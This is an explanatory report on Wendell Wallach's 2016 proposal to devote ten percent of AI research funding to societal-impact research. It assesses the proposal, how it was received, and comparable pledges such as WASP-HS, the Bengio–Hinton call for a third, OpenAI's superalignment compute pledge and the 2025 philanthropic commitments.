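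An official under pressure to reach ten percent could also relabel spending in the real federal accounts. NITRD's figures for 2025 include $255 million of AI money for human interaction with computers, which covers interface design, and $68 million for education and workforce. Together they make up 7.7 percent of the base. NITRD doesn't describe either as societal-impact research, but the official might. The official could look for the remaining 2.3 percent in core AI, which includes work on making systems controllable and on "empowering" workers.

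The best protection is probably to award the ten percent through a separate competition, as NIH did with its ELSI grants, so that reviewers could reject a proposal about screen layouts. Funders could also count only spending above what they spent on such work in the year before the rule began.

### What is spent now

The official accounts give no sound total for spending on the societal impact of AI, so they cannot be used to work out how far current spending is from ten percent. NITRD divides federal computing research into twelve categories, and none of them is societal impact. Companies report in the NCSES survey how much of their R&D concerns AI, but the published results do not separate out work on AI's consequences.

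Individual grant programmes give some idea of scale. The best documented from Wallach's time is in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015), which lists the nonprofit's recommended awards. The list covers a single round of grants, so it can't serve as a national estimate. The programme was for AI safety, so the $11 million can't be counted as societal-impact spending either. The list does include $1.5 million for a strategic research centre under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and $180,000 for Wallach's own project on control and responsible innovation, which seems to be the workshop grant he received from Musk's money. Ten percent of federal AI research funding in 2015 would have been ten times the whole programme.

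### Is a fixed share a good instrument?

A percentage target has the advantage of growing with the field. Business AI R&D spending in the United States tripled between 2020 and 2023, so ten percent of it would have risen from $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion. The target is also fairly easy to check, since an auditor needs only two numbers, but only once somebody has defined what each one includes.

However, the need for the research may not follow spending on the technology. Buntz (2026) reports in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that the White House's budget proposal of April 2026 included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers. If hardware counted towards the base, that purchase would add $120 million for research on society, more than the entire ten percent in 2015, although a bigger computer doesn't obviously raise that many new questions about jobs or the law.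 Conversely, the 2026 request would have cut the share by a third in a year, though nothing suggests that AI's effect on people was about to shrink by as much.

Supporters can reply that nobody has a better measure of need. Spending at least shows where a technology is heading before the products arrive, whereas people would argue every year over a direct estimate of future harm. Funders can also smooth out the jumps by leaving out equipment and by using a three-year average. Ten percent of the average for 2024 to 2026 would be $364 million even if Congress had accepted the whole cut.

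A shortage of researchers is a more practical worry. Assuming one researcher costs $200,000 a year, $419 million would pay for about 2,100 researchers for a year, and $6.55 billion would pay for almost 33,000. Companies already attract much of the technical talent. According to Brookings, nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Klyman and colleagues put average pay for a US computer science professor at $113,000, compared with $335,000 for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta.

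But much of this work needs economists, lawyers and sociologists, and industry isn't competing for them nearly as hard. Funding also draws people into a field, as it did in genetics and nanotechnology. A funder could start at 2 percent and add two points a year, which would give universities four years to train people before the share reached ten. This answers the objection well for the federal base, but it is much less convincing for the combined base, where even 2 percent would be $1.3 billion in the first year.

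The most serious objection is that a set-aside of public money cannot bind companies. Businesses funded 75 percent of all US R&D in 2024, according to the National Science Board. Their share of AI research is even higher, at 95 percent of the $65.5 billion in the combined base for 2023. Ten percent of federal AI research funding would have been $312 million that year, or about 0.5 percent of the combined total. To reach ten percent of that total alone, the government would have had to spend more than twice its entire AI research budget on societal impacts.

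A government can study the effects of a company's products without the company's money. According to the summary of NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, the 2016 federal strategy was meant to pay particular attention to areas that industry was unlikely to address, and the social harms of a firm's own products are a good candidate. An economist can measure wages in towns with automated warehouses whether or not the warehouse owner agrees. To audit a private AI system, however, outside researchers usually need access that only the owner can give. A funding share would pay for the auditors, but lawmakers would have to require the access separately.

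## Did anyone take up the idea?

No government, company or foundation is known to have adopted Wallach's ten percent proposal. A few outlets repeated it the week he made it, and other people have since proposed setting aside shares of AI budgets, but there is no evidence that they got the idea from him. Wallach seems to have stopped using the figure.

### Coverage in 2016

Yale and Defense One both reported the ten percent proposal within days of the AAAS meeting. The Future of Life Institute repeated it on February 19 in *X-risk News of the Week* (Conn, 2016), which copied the three recommendations from Defense One into an update at the end of a post about AI conferences, an IBM prize and nuclear weapons. Conn introduced them as a compromise on autonomous weapons, which fits the presidential order but is an odd description of a research budget, and did not say whether the institute agreed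 with them. Apart from Wallach's own university, only Defense One seems to have picked up the proposal independently.

The Future of Life Institute could have acted on the proposal as well as reporting it. When it announced its safety grants in 2015, it planned to hold back $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. Ten percent of that would have been $400,000, but Conn's post treated Wallach's proposal as news about a grant winner rather than advice the institute might follow.

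Other coverage omitted the proposal even where it would have fitted. Zillman (2016) reported on the same AAAS meeting for Fortune in *Scientists Warn that Robots and Artificial Intelligence Could Eliminate Work*. Her main source was Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, who expected driving to be fully automated within 25 years and most driving jobs to disappear. She wrote that the scientists wanted policies to make AI serve the social good, but she did not mention Wallach or a funding share, and her only ten percent figure is the proportion of American jobs that involve operating a vehicle.

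Pauwels's review in Issues in Science and Technology that summer also did not mention the funding share. This is weaker evidence of neglect, because she was reviewing a book from the year before. Still, she could naturally have brought up money when she quoted a critic who called the government's oversight of new materials "resource-starved".

### Wallach's workshops

In 2015, the institute recommended a $180,000 grant for Wallach's workshops, the largest of four grants for conferences and education. He didn't ask for ten percent until months later, so the grant can't have been a response to his proposal.

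The workshops gave Wallach a good opportunity to develop the idea, because the participants were well placed to judge whether a fixed share was workable. He organized them with Marchant and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman. There were three two-day meetings of 20 to 25 people each, the last in spring 2018. The participants included Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, researchers from Google DeepMind, and an officer of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety.

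*Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, the draft final report by Wallach, Gomes and colleagues, makes three core recommendations, none of which includes a percentage. The first is to hold an international congress on governing AI. The second is for universities to train scholars who can work across AI, social science and ethics, and for foundations and governments to help pay for research centres that combine these fields. The third is for the same funders to support detailed studies of AI's benefits and problems in one sector of the economy at a time, beginning with health care.

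The third recommendation is the closest to the 2016 proposal. Wallach and colleagues wanted a study of American health care to cover medical research, clinical practice and public health, and to include nurses, patients and hospital administrators, whom broader projects might overlook. They argued that it was urgent because companies were often putting AI into use before anyone had fully considered the consequences. The study would be research on societal impact, but they gave no budget for it.

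The second recommendation mixes societal and technical research. The centres would employ social scientists and philosophers, but Wallach and colleagues particularly wanted money for ways to build sensitivity to human values into computer systems, and they urged funders to back as many approaches as possible. Much of that work would be technical safety research, which mostly falls outside a share of funding set aside for societal impacts.

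The rest of the document doesn't discuss the figure either. The words "ten percent" appear only when Russell asks whether even a ten percent chance of superintelligence within fifty years would justify starting work on its safety. On how much money the safety of human-level AI needs, Wallach and colleagues said only that considerable funding already existed and that how much more to provide was "subject for debate".

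The group probably left out the ten percent proposal for two reasons. It had set aside unemployment and autonomous weapons because it thought others were giving them more serious attention, and unemployment was the main example in Defense One's account of what the ten percent was for. The participants also disagreed about priorities. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who contributed a chapter, reported that many researchers in machine ethics feared that talk of superintelligence would divert limited funds from nearer problems, and that many on the other side thought even a small chance of catastrophe justified intensive work now. This disagreement over how to divide the money would have made it hard to agree on a share for societal impacts.

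In the document, Wallach and Marchant did suggest that funding agencies could require grant recipients to follow codes of conduct. This would use the whole research budget to influence behaviour without moving any of it to social research. It is cheaper than a set-aside, but it only helps once somebody has done the research needed to write a good code.

Wallach put much more effort into his committee. By 2018 he and Marchant were proposing an international body instead of an American one, though they acknowledged that no country had yet set one up. That September, about 70 people met in New York to plan the congress. In Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024), he recalled that the congress was scheduled for a few months after COVID-19 struck and shrank to a fairly small event.

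### What he has said since

Wallach continued to complain about money after 2018, but in general terms. In Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics, with Wendell Wallach* (2021), he said that for most of his two decades in the ethics of new technologies there had been no incentives to enter the field, and he welcomed the research centres that were starting to appear. His interviewer, Anja Kaspersen, who had attended all three workshops, said that people needed to invest as much in a system's security as in the system itself, and he replied, "Exactly." His reply shouldn't count as a new proposal to split funding evenly, because the phrase was hers, it concerned security, and he moved straight on to trust.

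In the June 2024 interview he said that "hardly any money" was going into AI safety and security research compared with the billions spent on expanding language models. The same kind of complaint led to the 2016 proposal, but this time he did not mention the ten percent figure, and he spoke of safety and security rather than societal impact. He may have revived the figure since then, but if so it has attracted little notice.

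### Government plans

The Obama administration published a national strategy for AI research in October 2016, eight months after Wallach's talk. One of its seven goals was to understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI. That phrase comes from the genome programme, so it is not evidence that Wallach influenced the strategy.

The strategy reserved no money for this goal and left each agency to choose its research according to its own mission and budget. Much of the section on ethics also concerned design, such as how to build AI systems that are fair and transparent or that can take ethical rules into account, so an agency could have followed it closely without hiring an economist or a sociologist.

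The Trump administration updated the strategy in 2019 and the Biden administration in 2023. Both kept the goal but did not set a share of funding for it. The 2023 version gave more attention to social research, including work on AI's broader effects. Individual programmes had their own small budgets. In 2024 the National Science Foundation and several philanthropic partners offered about $16 million for research on responsible technology, not all of it about AI. Ten percent of federal AI research funding in 2023 would have been about twenty times as much.

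Wallach warned in the 2024 interview that Biden's AI measures could "disappear tomorrow" under another president. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mostly about speeding up development, but it also called for a Department of Labor research hub to study AI's effects on jobs, one of the subjects Wallach had in mind. The plan gave the hub no fixed share of research spending, and the administration's 2026 budget request would have cut overall funding for AI research.

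People outside government were still asking for more in late 2025. In USC Viterbi's *Why Talk About AI Governance if AI Isn’t Governable?* (2025), the computer scientist Mayank Kejriwal argued for a national policy of partnerships between universities and companies to support AI safety and interpretability, the study of how AI systems produce their results. Both fields are mainly technical, so his proposal is related to Wallach's but distinct from it.

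### A close match in Sweden

The closest match to Wallach's ten percent is probably in Sweden, where the money comes from private foundations. The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program is a technical research programme with a total budget of about 6.2 billion kronor, most of it from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. In 2019 a related foundation started a separate programme, WASP-HS, for scholars in the humanities and social sciences who study how AI and autonomous systems affect people and society. The foundation committed up to 660 million kronor over about ten years.

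That is just under ten percent of the two budgets combined. The match with Wallach's figure is probably a coincidence, since nothing connects the programme to him and the foundation promised a sum rather than a percentage. The two programmes also cover different periods, so the share in any one year could be higher or lower.

Even so, the Wallenberg foundations' initiative shows that a funder can spend about this much on societal impacts alongside a large technical programme, and can give the money directly to separate research groups rather than through the engineers' grants. The initiative also includes a graduate school, which is a sensible way to deal with a shortage of qualified people. But the foundations control their own money, as Watson controlled the genome centre's, and they didn't have to persuade a whole industry.

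### Larger shares for safety

Two later proposals are much better known than Wallach's. In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 others published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Three months earlier, OpenAI had pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning AI systems much smarter than people.

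| Proposal | Who pays | Share of what | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallach, 2016 | Not specified | 10% of AI and robotics research funding | Studying, managing and adapting to societal impact |
| Bengio, Hinton and others, 2023 | Major technology companies and public funders | At least a third of their AI R&D budgets | Safety and ethical use |
| OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023, over four years | Aligning superintelligent AI |

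The call for a third is more practical than Wallach's proposal in one respect. It specifies who should pay, so a single company could comply without waiting for others. It is also more than three times as expensive. A third of what American companies and the federal government spent on AI R&D in 2023 would be almost $22 billion.

But a bigger share for safety would not necessarily produce more research on society. Most of the research problems that Bengio and his co-authors listed are technical, such as making AI systems honest and robust and testing them for dangerous abilities. The target also covers "ethical use", which could include work by economists and lawyers, but a company could spend the entire third on engineers and still reasonably claim to have met it.

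Four of the 2023 paper's 24 authors (Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the roboticist Anca Dragan) are listed as participants in Wallach's workshops, where they could have heard about his ten percent proposal. But Wallach and colleagues recorded no discussion of a funding share, and the paper's authors had an obvious reason of their own to ask for one, because companies were spending very little on safety compared with making AI more capable. No major company or government appears to have committed to spending a third.

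OpenAI's pledge is the only one of the three made by an organisation that controlled the promised resource. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led the new team, which had four years to solve the problem. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to the promised fifth and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests.

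Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that August that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. Unlike the original pledge, this one did not reserve the computing power for a separate team working on one problem, and "safety efforts" could include the routine testing that any company does before it releases a product. An agency would be doing much the same if it counted its software testing towards a target for social research.

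The original pledge was also weak because it covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. If the company's total supply grew tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2 percent of it. Even if OpenAI had kept its word, the pledged share would have shrunk as the supply grew, unlike Wallach's fixed percentage.

### The big pledges of 2025

Foundations and companies made several very large funding commitments in 2025, most of which run beyond 2026. The Kavli Foundation's *Funding for AI and Other Discoveries* divides most AI philanthropy into support for beneficial uses and efforts to reduce AI's dangers. Research on AI's effects on society can serve either aim, but funders can easily pursue both without paying for any such research.

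The commitment most like Wallach's proposal is Humanity AI. Ten foundations, including the MacArthur and Ford foundations, announced it in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years for work on AI in areas such as democracy, education, culture and jobs. That averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of what ten percent of federal AI research funding would have provided in 2025. The money is for advocacy and practical projects as well as research, so the amount that would count towards Wallach's share is smaller.

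OpenAI's nonprofit parent announced a far larger sum the same month, an initial $25 billion for health research and for technical ways of making society more resilient to AI, with no deadline for spending it. Curing diseases with AI isn't research on AI's effects on society, though it could well do more good than many studies of wages.

Microsoft promised schools, colleges and nonprofits more than $4 billion in cash and technology over five years, and Google promised $1 billion over three years for AI training and tools in American higher education. Both commitments could help people adapt, but they also teach future customers to use the companies' products. Part of the value is the companies' own software, which costs them much less to give away than the same amount in cash.

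Wallach (2022) had already criticised this kind of giving in a Fortune opinion piece. He complained that technology firms and wealthy donors readily funded university research that served their interests and programmes that trained students to join the technology economy, while humanities scholars struggled to find money. He thought the industry's "university capture" was nearly complete.

Companies have paid for independent research on AI's effects, but with much less money. Anthropic's Economic Futures Program, which began in June 2025, offered researchers grants of up to $50,000 to study how AI affects work and productivity. It would take 2,000 grants of the maximum size to match one year of Humanity AI's funding.
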